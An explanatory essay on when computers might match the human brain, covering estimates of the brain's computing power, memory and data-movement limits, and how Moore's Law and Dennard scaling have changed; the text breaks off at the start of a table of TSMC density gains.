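# Moore's Law and the Timing of Brain-Scale Computing: Steady Scaling or Hardware Breakthroughs

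## The argument and the quantities it uses

Brain-scale computing is computing that matches the capacity of a human brain. Since the 1970s engineers and futurists have tried to date its arrival, mostly by estimating how much computing a brain does, plotting how fast computers improve, and finding the year when computers reach that level. Anyone who accepts the inputs will get the same year, so the disputes are about the inputs and what the year means. Some critics doubt that ordinary chip progress can get computers that far. If they are right, the date depends on the invention of new kinds of hardware. Others hold that machine intelligence has been held back more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of hardware.

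Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took up the question early. In the 1970s he was programming a computer to judge depth from pairs of images. As Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the mainframe was hugely inadequate even for that, so matching a whole nervous system had to be even further off. He brought the argument to a wider readership in the 1980s and 1990s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also took it up. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) forecast machines of greater-than-human intelligence from the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the argument in the 2000s, in essays such as *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and magazine pieces such as Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*. In the same decade Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne,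 applied similar reasoning to his Blue Brain Project, an attempt to build a simulated brain cell by cell. "What is holding us back now are the computers," he told Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*. According to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he had gone to IBM for a machine some years before, "but it was too early".

### Neurons, chips and units

A human brain has about 10^11 (a hundred billion) neurons, nerve cells that signal to other cells with electrical impulses called spikes. In *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, an investigation for the grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) uses an average firing rate of only about 0.1 to 1 spikes per second per neuron. A spike travels along a fibre called the axon to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, of which the brain has 10^14 to 10^15. At a synapse, the spike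 can release chemicals that influence whether the receiving neuron fires.

A transistor is an electronic switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. Moravec (1998) writes in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that a chip in the mid-1970s held about ten thousand components, just enough for an entire computer. A computer's processor carries out instructions, and its memory holds the program and its data. Moravec observed that processor speed and memory size had stayed in proportion throughout the history of computing. A machine with one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second takes about a second to run through its memory once. The best evidence, he noted, is that a brain stores most of its memory in its synapses, the junctions that also pass its signals, so it has no comparable division between processor and memory.

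Older writers measure speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a program. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997. Later writers prefer FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. Carlsmith's example is the V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. There is no exact conversion between the two units because some instructions do more than others, but treating 1 MIPS as a million operations per second does little harm when estimates are uncertain by factors of a thousand. A more serious limitation is that neither unit measures a computer's memory or how quickly data can move in and out of it, and a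 shortage of either will leave the processor idle.

### The timing argument

In these units the argument has three premises.

1. A human brain is worth a certain amount of computing.
2. The computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially.
3. The growth lasts until the amount in premise 1 costs no more than someone will pay.

It follows that brain-scale computing arrives in a year that one can calculate.

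A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double, so a quantity with a doubling time of two years grows 32-fold in a decade. Kurzweil illustrates this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asked his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about four billion grains, which is a large field's worth. Filling the whole board would take rice fields with twice the surface area of the Earth.

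The calculation itself is short. Let N be the computing that a brain is worth, in FLOP/s. Let p be the price-performance of today's hardware, in FLOP/s per dollar, B the budget in dollars, and T the doubling time of price-performance in years. The budget buys p × B today, so hardware has to improve by a factor of N / (p × B), and the wait is

years = T × log2( N / (p × B) )

where log2 gives the number of doublings in that factor. Suppose the budget now buys a thousandth of what a brain needs. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so the wait is ten doubling times, which comes to twenty years if price-performance doubles every two years and ten if it doubles every year.

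The logarithm explains why forecasters have worried so little about how poorly anyone understands the brain. If the true value of N is a thousand times higher than the estimate, reaching it takes only ten more doublings. Kurzweil himself argues that even estimates that differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) shift his dates by relatively few years. The arithmetic is right, but the shift is small only if the doubling time is short. Ten extra doublings take ten years at one doubling a year and thirty years at one every three. An error in T matters more because it changes the entire wait in proportion, and if growth stops short of the target, there is no arrival date to forecast.

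Premise 2 is often confused with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on an economical chip doubles about every two years. Packing more transistors onto a chip is only one way to make computing cheaper. Kurzweil argues for tracking speed per unit cost because that measure also reflects better computer design, such as having many processors work in parallel. He and Moravec also held that the doubling time was getting shorter. The argument doesn't need that claim, since a constant doubling time also yields a date, though a later one.

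Premise 3 includes a price, which affects the predicted date. Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already nearly powerful enough to match a brain, but he did not expect anyone to use a rare $20 million machine to create one artificial human when humans were plentiful and inexpensive. He suggested that human-like machines would make economic sense when the computers serving as their brains cost about $1,000. The two prices differ by a factor of 20,000, or a little over fourteen doublings. Choosing one price over the other therefore moves the date by fourteen years at one doubling a year, or by almost thirty at one every two years.

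Moravec's own choice of budget fell steadily. He recalled that in the 1970s he had imagined an effort like the Apollo moon programme, at a few billion dollars, then later a single supercomputer, then a $10,000 machine, and finally a $1,000 personal computer. A model from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, instead draws the budget at random from between a million and a billion dollars. That seems better, because we can't predict from hardware trends how much a buyer will think a brain is worth, and the range in the Oxford model alone is equivalent to about ten doublings.

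### The case for new hardware

The rival argument starts from the same first premise and departs from it at the second.

1. A human brain is worth a certain amount of computing.
2. Steady scaling, which means refining the existing technology, chiefly by making transistors smaller and cheaper, will stop or become very slow.
3. It will do so before the amount in premise 1 is affordable.

The date then depends on when a hardware breakthrough (a new type of device or architecture) occurs, which cannot be predicted from the trend line for the old technology.

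There are physical and economic reasons to expect scaling to stop. A transistor cannot shrink below a few atoms, electrons leak through barriers long before that, and tightly packed components produce heat that is hard to remove. Each generation of chip factory also costs more than the last. Moravec knew these worries from a wave of articles in 1996. He replied that experienced engineers had published similar warnings in the mid-1970s, and that chip progress had then sped up because research laboratories already had solutions. He expected existing techniques to last another decade, with new components entering chips gradually towards the end of it. He thought molecular and quantum computers would matter eventually, but that human-like robots would probably arrive without them. Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust the next warning but a much weaker reason to think that no limit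 exists, and Moravec's argument required scaling to continue for about three decades.

A higher estimate of the brain's computing power can also lead to the rival conclusion. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, agreed with Moravec about how far computers had to go. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which would have left the hardware of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short. Closing a gap of that size would take 33 doublings, or 66 years at one doubling every two years. If the minority was right, Vinge thought, hardware performance might level off before closing the gap, because no machines would be clever enough to automate the design of better ones.

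Kurzweil's position combines steady scaling with hardware breakthroughs. He agrees that Moore's Law will end, because in his account every technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a plateau. But he expects a successor to take over each time, so that computing per dollar keeps growing through the change. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books quotes his assurance that another technology will "pick up where Moore's Law will have left off, without missing a beat". Kurzweil therefore relies on hardware breakthroughs as heavily as the critics do, but they disagree about whether breakthroughs will come on time. He treats them as a regular product of the trend, on the evidence of at least four earlier transitions, which is a small sample. The critics see no reason why the next should come when it is needed. His predicted dates would hold unless the successor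 came years late or raised performance well above the old trend.

### The view that hardware does not set the date

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and Moravec's adviser, rejected the premise that hardware was the obstacle. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most researchers in the field believed human-level intelligence required fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would come. Moravec remembered him joking that the field still needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

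Many people who use the timing argument accept a milder form of this view. Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so that thinking machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) estimates the brain's processing power and when hardware will match it, then turns to ways of creating the software. On this reading, the calculation gives a date for the hardware, and intelligence arrives separately and later. It might not arrive later, though, since a clever enough program might need less computing than a brain does.

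Carlsmith restates the objection for machine learning, in which engineers train a program by running it many times instead of writing its behaviour directly. The Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about five million games. A computer that could run a brain-equivalent program might therefore be much too slow to train one. But training also weakens McCarthy's position, because it turns computing and data into software that nobody would know how to write, so faster hardware can make up for at least some of the missing ideas.

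Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, find that hardware constrains simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, through memory capacity and the links between processors more than through raw speed. For copying brains rather than matching them, they regard the lack of data about real brains as a more fundamental limit than hardware.

### Three meanings of "brain-scale"

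All these positions refer to the amount of computing equivalent to a brain, but writers have meant at least three different things by that.

In one sense, a computer is brain-scale if it could match the brain's performance by any method. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks are needed to bridge a river when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Estimating how many bricks would do the job of that much steel gives a number that is enough, though perhaps far more than the minimum. The new bridge need not resemble the old one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, matched a human skill by a different method. It examined 200 million positions a second, and its builders did not try to make it think like a person.

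In another sense the computer must simulate as many neurons and synapses as a brain has. Zanichelli and colleagues report that feasibility studies on large clusters of graphics processors have come close to this for the human brain, using simplified neurons. The computation needed depends heavily on how much the neurons are simplified. A point neuron has no shape and only adds up its inputs until they cross a threshold. According to Lehrer, a neuron in the Blue Brain model consisted of some 400 compartments, each of which the computer had to simulate separately. A simulation with the full number of cells may still have the wrong connections between them.

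The most demanding sense is whole brain emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe in *Whole Brain Emulation* as scanning one particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Such a model has to reproduce both the behaviour and its internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the author's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

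A computer can be brain-scale in one of these senses and far from it in another, so a date worked out for one sense does not carry over to the others. Moravec's estimate assumed very efficient programs that imitate the combined behavior of groups of about a thousand neurons. He added that the same computing power, divided among the brain's neurons, would probably not be enough to simulate a real neuron. A machine that met his target could therefore still be far too small for Markram's purposes.

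## How much computing a human brain is worth

Nobody can measure a brain's speed in FLOP/s directly, so every estimate relies on an indirect argument. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) sorts these arguments into four methods. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computing power that job requires to the whole brain. The mechanistic method adds up the computing power needed to model the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information.

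### Scaling up from the retina

The best-known functional estimate is Moravec's. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. A human retina has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million fibres lead from it to the rest of the brain. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling how the light differs across the patch (an edge) or from moment to moment (a movement). Moravec counts this as a million detections, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one comparable detection, which gives

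100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain comes to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The retina is a sensible place to start because neuroscientists know roughly what it does, and they can control the light that goes in and record the spikes that come out. Scaling up to the whole brain is harder to justify. Moravec scales by size, but a brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as a retina, so scaling by neurons would give a million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. Ralph Merkle's similar calculation in 1989 gave a range that also spans a factor of 100, from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Neither way of scaling is clearly right, because neurons elsewhere in the brain may do more than retinal ones, or different things.

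It is also uncertain whether 100 instructions per detection capture everything the retina does. Researchers have since trained deep neural networks to predict the spikes of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates that deep-network models of neurons need roughly 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. Even at the bottom of that range, a million cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. But models that need much less computing also predict responses well. The neuroscientist Markus Meister reported in a 2016 talk that a simple model's predictions had an 80% correlation with a cell's responses to a film. The cell's own responses to repeated showings correlated with each other at only 85 to 90%, so the simple model had captured most of what there was to predict. The deep networks are therefore weak evidence that the retina needs so much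 computing.

Other functional estimates are close to Moravec's. In 2005, Kurzweil obtained 10^14 calculations per second from a program that located sounds, and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum that needed about 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron. In 2019, Eric Drexler compared the brain with deep networks for vision, speech and translation and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was enough. All these estimates depend on a guess about how much of the brain does a given task, and nobody knows precisely what most regions do.

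### Counting synapses

The most common mechanistic estimate multiplies three numbers:

computing per second = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

Kurzweil used this approach in 1999 to estimate that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, for a total of 10^14 connections, and 200 calculations per second at each connection. In 2005 he explained that rate by saying a connection takes five milliseconds to reset before it can act again. He also gave an upper bound of 10^19 calculations per second for simulating a personality. This allows 1,000 calculations for every event at a synapse, to cover the ways a neuron's inputs affect one another.

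The weak point in Kurzweil's estimate is the rate of 200 calculations a second at each connection. Reset time gives a connection's maximum rate, but most neurons are quiet most of the time. Neurons recorded in living brains usually fire fewer than ten times a second, and even that probably overstates the average because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At one spike a second, with one calculation per spike at each connection, Kurzweil's other numbers give 10^14 calculations a second, the same as Moravec's estimate. Bostrom's 1998 figure of 10^17 has the same problem, because it assumes 100 signals a second at each of 5,000 synapses per neuron.

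Published estimates of this type run from about 10^12 to 10^17. Carlsmith points out that they differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate they assume. They all assume that events at synapses are the right thing to count, so similar answers do little to confirm that assumption.

Carlsmith's own version assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. The low estimate is one operation for each spike that reaches a synapse. A spike either happens or it doesn't, and its main effect is to raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent that with a single addition, and eight bits of precision would probably be enough.

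The high estimate includes details that the addition leaves out. A spike's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate counts 40 operations for reproducing that curve. Synapses also sometimes release no chemical when a spike arrives. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations for such complications, which raises the top of the range to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would cover learning as well.

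This method counts no operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving. Many simulators instead update every synapse at every time-step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, each of which may take several operations. Estimates based on the same anatomy can therefore differ a thousandfold, depending on the program used for the simulation.

### Computation inside the neuron

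Working out when each neuron fires can take a lot of computation, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. A neuron model usually has to repeat the calculation at every time-step, whether or not the neuron fires, and some models are very computationally demanding. Carlsmith compares several, each scaled up to 10^11 neurons.

| Model of a neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
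|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, a point neuron that reproduces many firing patterns | 13 per millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with equations for the ion channels but no branches | 120 per 0.1 millisecond | 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate a biophysically detailed neuron | 10^7 per millisecond | 10^21 |
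| The biophysically detailed neuron itself | perhaps 10^10 per millisecond | perhaps 10^24 |

The last figure is a loose extrapolation. Even without it, the choice of model changes the total by a factor of a hundred million.

The main reason to think that modeling a neuron takes a lot of computing is its dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs. Dendrites process these inputs as well as passing them to the cell body. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can reinforce one another, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies.

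In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a neuron is. They took a detailed computer model of a cell from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers. When they removed the currents through the cell's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain.

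In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a similar total, 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith includes in his survey. Dettmers objected that calculations like Kurzweil's treat a neuron as merely adding up its inputs. Recent experiments had shown that spikes in the dendrites help neurons process what an animal sees. He therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, the type then standard for recognizing images, and counted the operations these networks would need. He called the total a lower bound because it left out the work of proteins and genes. From this estimate and his doubts about the growth of memory and network speeds, he concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

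Dettmers's total of 10^21 FLOP/s is hard to defend as a lower bound because it is the computation needed for one way of modelling the electrical signals, and another way might do the same work with less. He used convolution, a computationally intensive operation, to represent how charge spreads along a dendrite. He acknowledged that brain simulators reproduce the activity of real neurons with approximations that need less computation, but he preferred convolution because a network built from it can learn.

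Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Carlsmith's employer, offered a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. If a point neuron has 1,000 inputs, it needs 1,000 additions plus about ten operations to turn the sum into an output, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own ten-operation function, and the cell body combines the ten results in the same way. The total is then 1,120 operations, only slightly more. A branching tree cannot have more such branches than it has inputs, so even in the extreme case the number of operations rises only about elevenfold.

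That argument works for a program that already processes every input at every time-step, but it is much weaker for one that processes an input only when a spike arrives. At one spike a second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike per millisecond. If the program also has to compute 100 branch functions every millisecond, they will take far more computing than the additions, and the total could grow a hundredfold or more.

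The seven-layer network is weaker evidence than it looks, too. Its designers regarded its size as an upper limit and thought a smaller network could probably do the job. Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues had found in 2003 that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of another detailed neuron model. The difficulty of predicting a system also doesn't show how much useful computing it does. Forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, for example, which can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, teaching a single living neuron a task such as telling handwritten digits apart. If the neuron succeeded, the high estimates would become much more credible. Carlsmith guesses that a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, at 10^17 FLOP/s, already uses more computing than the brain's abilities require, though he calls dendrites the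 largest uncertainty in how much computing it takes to model when neurons fire.

### The cost of copying a brain in detail

The computing needed to emulate a particular brain depends on how much of its biology the copy must include. Sandberg and Bostrom made separate estimates for different levels of detail, each time multiplying the number of items to track by the operations needed to update one item and the number of updates per second. A terabyte in the table is 10^12 bytes.

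| What the emulation tracks | Number of items | Processing, FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking network of simple neurons | 10^15 connections | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each piece of each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Small molecules in each compartment | 10^18 concentrations | 10^25 | 10^6 |
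| Proteins as well | 10^19 concentrations | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| Every molecule separately | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

These figures are rough, and some contain errors. For the spiking network, the table's inputs are 10^15 connections, ten operations each and 1,000 updates a second. The product is 10^19, ten times the printed total, as Carlsmith also noticed. An appendix also gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for neurons divided into 10,000 compartments each, at 1,200 operations per compartment. But in the source paper, 1,200 operations cover only a millisecond. A full second would take 1.2 × 10^21 operations, which is much closer to the table's figure for a model of electrical activity.

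The figures in the memory column grow far more slowly at first than those in the processing column. Going from simple neurons to electrical compartments multiplies the processing by 10,000 but hardly changes the memory, because the finer model updates a similar amount of data much more often and with more arithmetic.

At a 2007 workshop on brain emulation held by Sandberg and Bostrom, attendees in an informal poll placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and small molecules, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The attendees were not a representative sample of neuroscientists, and even their range spanned seven orders of magnitude.

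### Physical limits and Carlsmith's odds

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 that a brain running on 20 watts could perform at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second, using a minimum of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The usual formula gives about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, which would lower the maximum to about 7 × 10^21 operations a second.

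Real neurons operate far below the ceiling set by the theoretical minimum energy per operation. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times that minimum. Dividing the ceiling by those factors leaves roughly 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second, which counts against the idea that the brain itself performs 10^21. A simulation could still need more, because a digital computer may need many operations to imitate one physical event.

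For the communication method, the research group AI Impacts estimated that signals in the brain cross connections between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 times a second. The few computers it examined made about 1.7 billion crossings a second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. At the same ratio, a brain would be worth about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But there is little reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio, since it has far more wiring for its size than a computer. Carlsmith did not check these estimates and gave them little space.

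After comparing the methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Both judgements assume the right software. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. His probabilities seem reasonable as betting odds, because the functional estimates and the simpler mechanistic ones give similar figures by different methods. But they are still one person's judgements, and he describes the science as "very far from settled".

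### Memory and the movement of data

Carlsmith assumes ample memory and fast data movement in all of his figures, but in practice too little memory or slow data movement can limit performance before processing speed does.

Storing the strengths of 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. Moravec made the same calculation and was pleased to find that 100 million megabytes of memory alongside 100 million MIPS matched the ratio he had seen in ordinary computers. One byte per synapse was a convenient guess. Studies that Sandberg and Bostrom cite suggest that a synapse stores between a quarter of a bit and five bits.

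The computer can't use the synapse strengths without also storing which neurons the synapses connect. Telling 10^11 neurons apart takes 37 bits, which rounds up to five bytes. If the computer keeps a list of targets for each neuron, every entry needs five bytes for the target and one for the strength, so the lists for 10^14 synapses take up 600 terabytes. A single V100 is fast enough for Moravec's estimate, but even the larger version has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so storing the lists would take almost 19,000 of them.

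The processors must then read what they have stored. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond reads the whole list 1,000 times a second, or 6 × 10^17 bytes per second. If it reads an entry only when a spike arrives, and each synapse receives one spike a second, it needs a thousandth of that rate. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the memory a dollar buys had grown tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times had taken 18.9 years to improve by the same factor, so larger memories were taking longer and longer to read through. They suggested using many small processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few powerful ones.

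A brain simulation divided among many processors has to send spikes between them, and FLOP/s figures leave out any resulting delay. At one spike per neuron per second, 10^11 spikes occur every second, and each has to reach between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. Some of those synapses will be on the same processor as the neuron that fired, but a spike that has to travel to another processor can delay the next time-step for the whole machine.

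One computing resource can sometimes substitute for another. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a simulation on the scale of a human brain in the 2000s, could not get the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synapses. His program instead recomputed the wiring at every time-step, which required much more arithmetic.

A machine that only had to match what people know might need far less memory. In 1986, Thomas Landauer used experiments on learning and forgetting to estimate that an adult remembers about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. The 600 terabytes in the example is nearly five million times as much. Memory tests may well miss skills that people cannot put into words, and the brain may need spare capacity to learn at all. Even so, the number of synapses is a poor guide to how much a person knows.

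### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ mainly because they model neurons differently, so better measurements of the brain's anatomy would not bring them much closer together. The choice of neuron model can change the answer by a factor of a hundred million or more, and the table of emulation levels covers 28 orders of magnitude. By comparison, the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of about ten, and the average firing rate by a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred.

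The estimates differ much less among people who mean the same thing by brain-scale. For matching the brain's performance, Moravec's 10^14, Drexler's 10^15 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 are within a factor of 200 of one another, though they count slightly different kinds of operation. Dettmers is the exception. He included the biology inside the neuron even for a machine that only had to be as capable as a person, because he thought it naive to expect a machine to match the brain with much less computing than the brain's cells perform. Estimates for emulating the brain remain far apart because no experiment has shown how much of that biology a copy could leave out.

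Some researchers assume that simple models that have worked are adequate until evidence shows that more detail is necessary, while others assume that the full complexity of the cell matters until evidence shows that some of it can safely be dropped. A complete working model of a small nervous system would help settle this, because researchers could simplify it step by step and see when its behaviour went wrong. The obvious candidate is the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions, and a shortage of computing was not the main obstacle.

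## What Moore's Law measures and how its trends have changed

The timing argument also needs a growth rate, which most people who use it take from Moore's Law. For decades, it mattered little whether they counted transistors or measured computing per dollar, because chips were becoming denser, faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient together, and writers called all of these trends Moore's Law. Since the mid-2000s the trends have moved at very different rates, so a forecaster who extends the wrong one can misjudge the date by decades.

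### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Moore argued that because a manufacturer prints all of a chip's components onto a silicon wafer together, adding more costs little and makes each one cheaper. But a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a flaw that ruins the whole chip. At any given time, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and noted that it had been doubling about every year. He saw no reason for that rate to change for at least ten years, which meant 65,000 components by 1975.

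This was a bold forecast, since Moore's graph included only four real chips, with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, according to Brooks in *The End of Moore's Law*. Brooks also explains why the doubling could go on for so long. A digital circuit only has to tell whether a signal is present, so engineers can keep halving the signal until almost none is left. And because chips are flat, the number of components that fit in a given area grows with the square of the reduction in feature size. Equipment that prints features 5,793 times smaller in each direction fits over 33 million times as many components into the same area.

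Moore returned to the subject ten years later, after he had co-founded Intel. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he split the growth since 1959 into three factors:

20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverer design) ≈ 65,000

Cleverer design, which wasted less of the chip's surface on insulation and connections, had contributed the most. Moore thought it could provide only another factor of four, because a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, was already packed almost as tightly as possible. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Charge-coupled memories then failed in the market because natural background radiation disturbed them (Mollick, 2006). The slowdown came almost immediately, so chips had fewer components than Moore had forecast, but he was right about the new rate.

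Mollick argues that "Moore's Law" is a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. By the early 1980s, people had switched to applying the law to memory chips, which held more transistors than microprocessors did. In another popular version, chip performance doubles every eighteen months, but Moore didn't claim this in either of his papers. Using eighteen months instead of two years in the timing formula shortens every predicted wait by a quarter.

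### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

Having more transistors doesn't make each of them faster. To increase their speed, the industry relied on a rule that Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, published with colleagues in 1974. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that if engineers reduce a transistor's voltage in proportion to its size, it switches faster and uses less energy, and the power per unit of chip area stays the same.

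The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that every length and voltage shrinks by a factor k. The same area then holds k² times as many transistors, and each can switch k times as often. The energy of one switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by k and the squared voltage by k², so the energy falls by k³. The power per unit area is therefore multiplied by

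k² × k × 1/k³ = 1.

With each new chip generation, k was about 1.4, so a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors and run 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter.

Chip makers followed the rule only loosely. They kept the supply voltage at five volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, then lowered it roughly in step with transistor size. Designers also doubled the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, with each generation. They exceeded the gains from shrinking alone partly by dividing the work into shorter steps. Horowitz and colleagues report that power per unit area rose thirtyfold over about two decades.

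Leakage current ended this period of growth. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Below the threshold it is supposed to be off, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to get through anyway. This thermal energy depends on temperature, not transistor size, so it doesn't fall as transistors shrink, and leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. In a hot chip, leakage rises tenfold for about every 100 millivolts the threshold drops (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006, *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*). Lowering the threshold by 200 millivolts would therefore increase leakage about a hundredfold. Engineers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but then the transistors would switch more slowly.

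Leakage had become a significant part of total power by the 90-nanometre (nm) generation, whose chips ran at about 1 to 1.2 volts. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre.) Dennard and colleagues concluded that lowering both voltages again would increase the total power needed for a given performance. At a constant voltage, shrinking reduces the energy of a switch by a factor of only k instead of k³. If clock speeds keep rising, power per unit area therefore grows by a factor of k², or fourfold over two generations.

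The insulating layer under the gate had also become too thin. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that it leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers switched to an insulator based on hafnium oxide in 2007. This did not solve the threshold voltage problem, and the same blog dates the end of rising clock speeds to that year.

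Dennard and colleagues proposed using the extra transistors for more processors instead of faster ones. They calculated that if voltage fell slightly, a 32-nm chip could hold four times as many processors as a 65-nm chip and use the same total power. Each processor would be about 32% faster, compared with twice as fast under the original rule. The industry roughly followed this approach. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, while the speed of a single processor levelled off at a few gigahertz (billions of steps a second).

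More processors help only if the work can be divided among them. In a brain simulation, processors can update many neurons at the same time, but sending spikes from one processor to another still takes time. Adding processors therefore helps more with simulating a larger brain than with making the simulation run faster.

### Density at the newest manufacturing steps

Density itself is now growing much more slowly. The clearest evidence comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips. It calls its current technology N2, or "2 nm", although no part of the transistor measures two nanometres. The gains below are TSMC's own figures, and those after N2P are targets.

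| Step | Gain in density | Volume production of the newer process |
|---|---|---|
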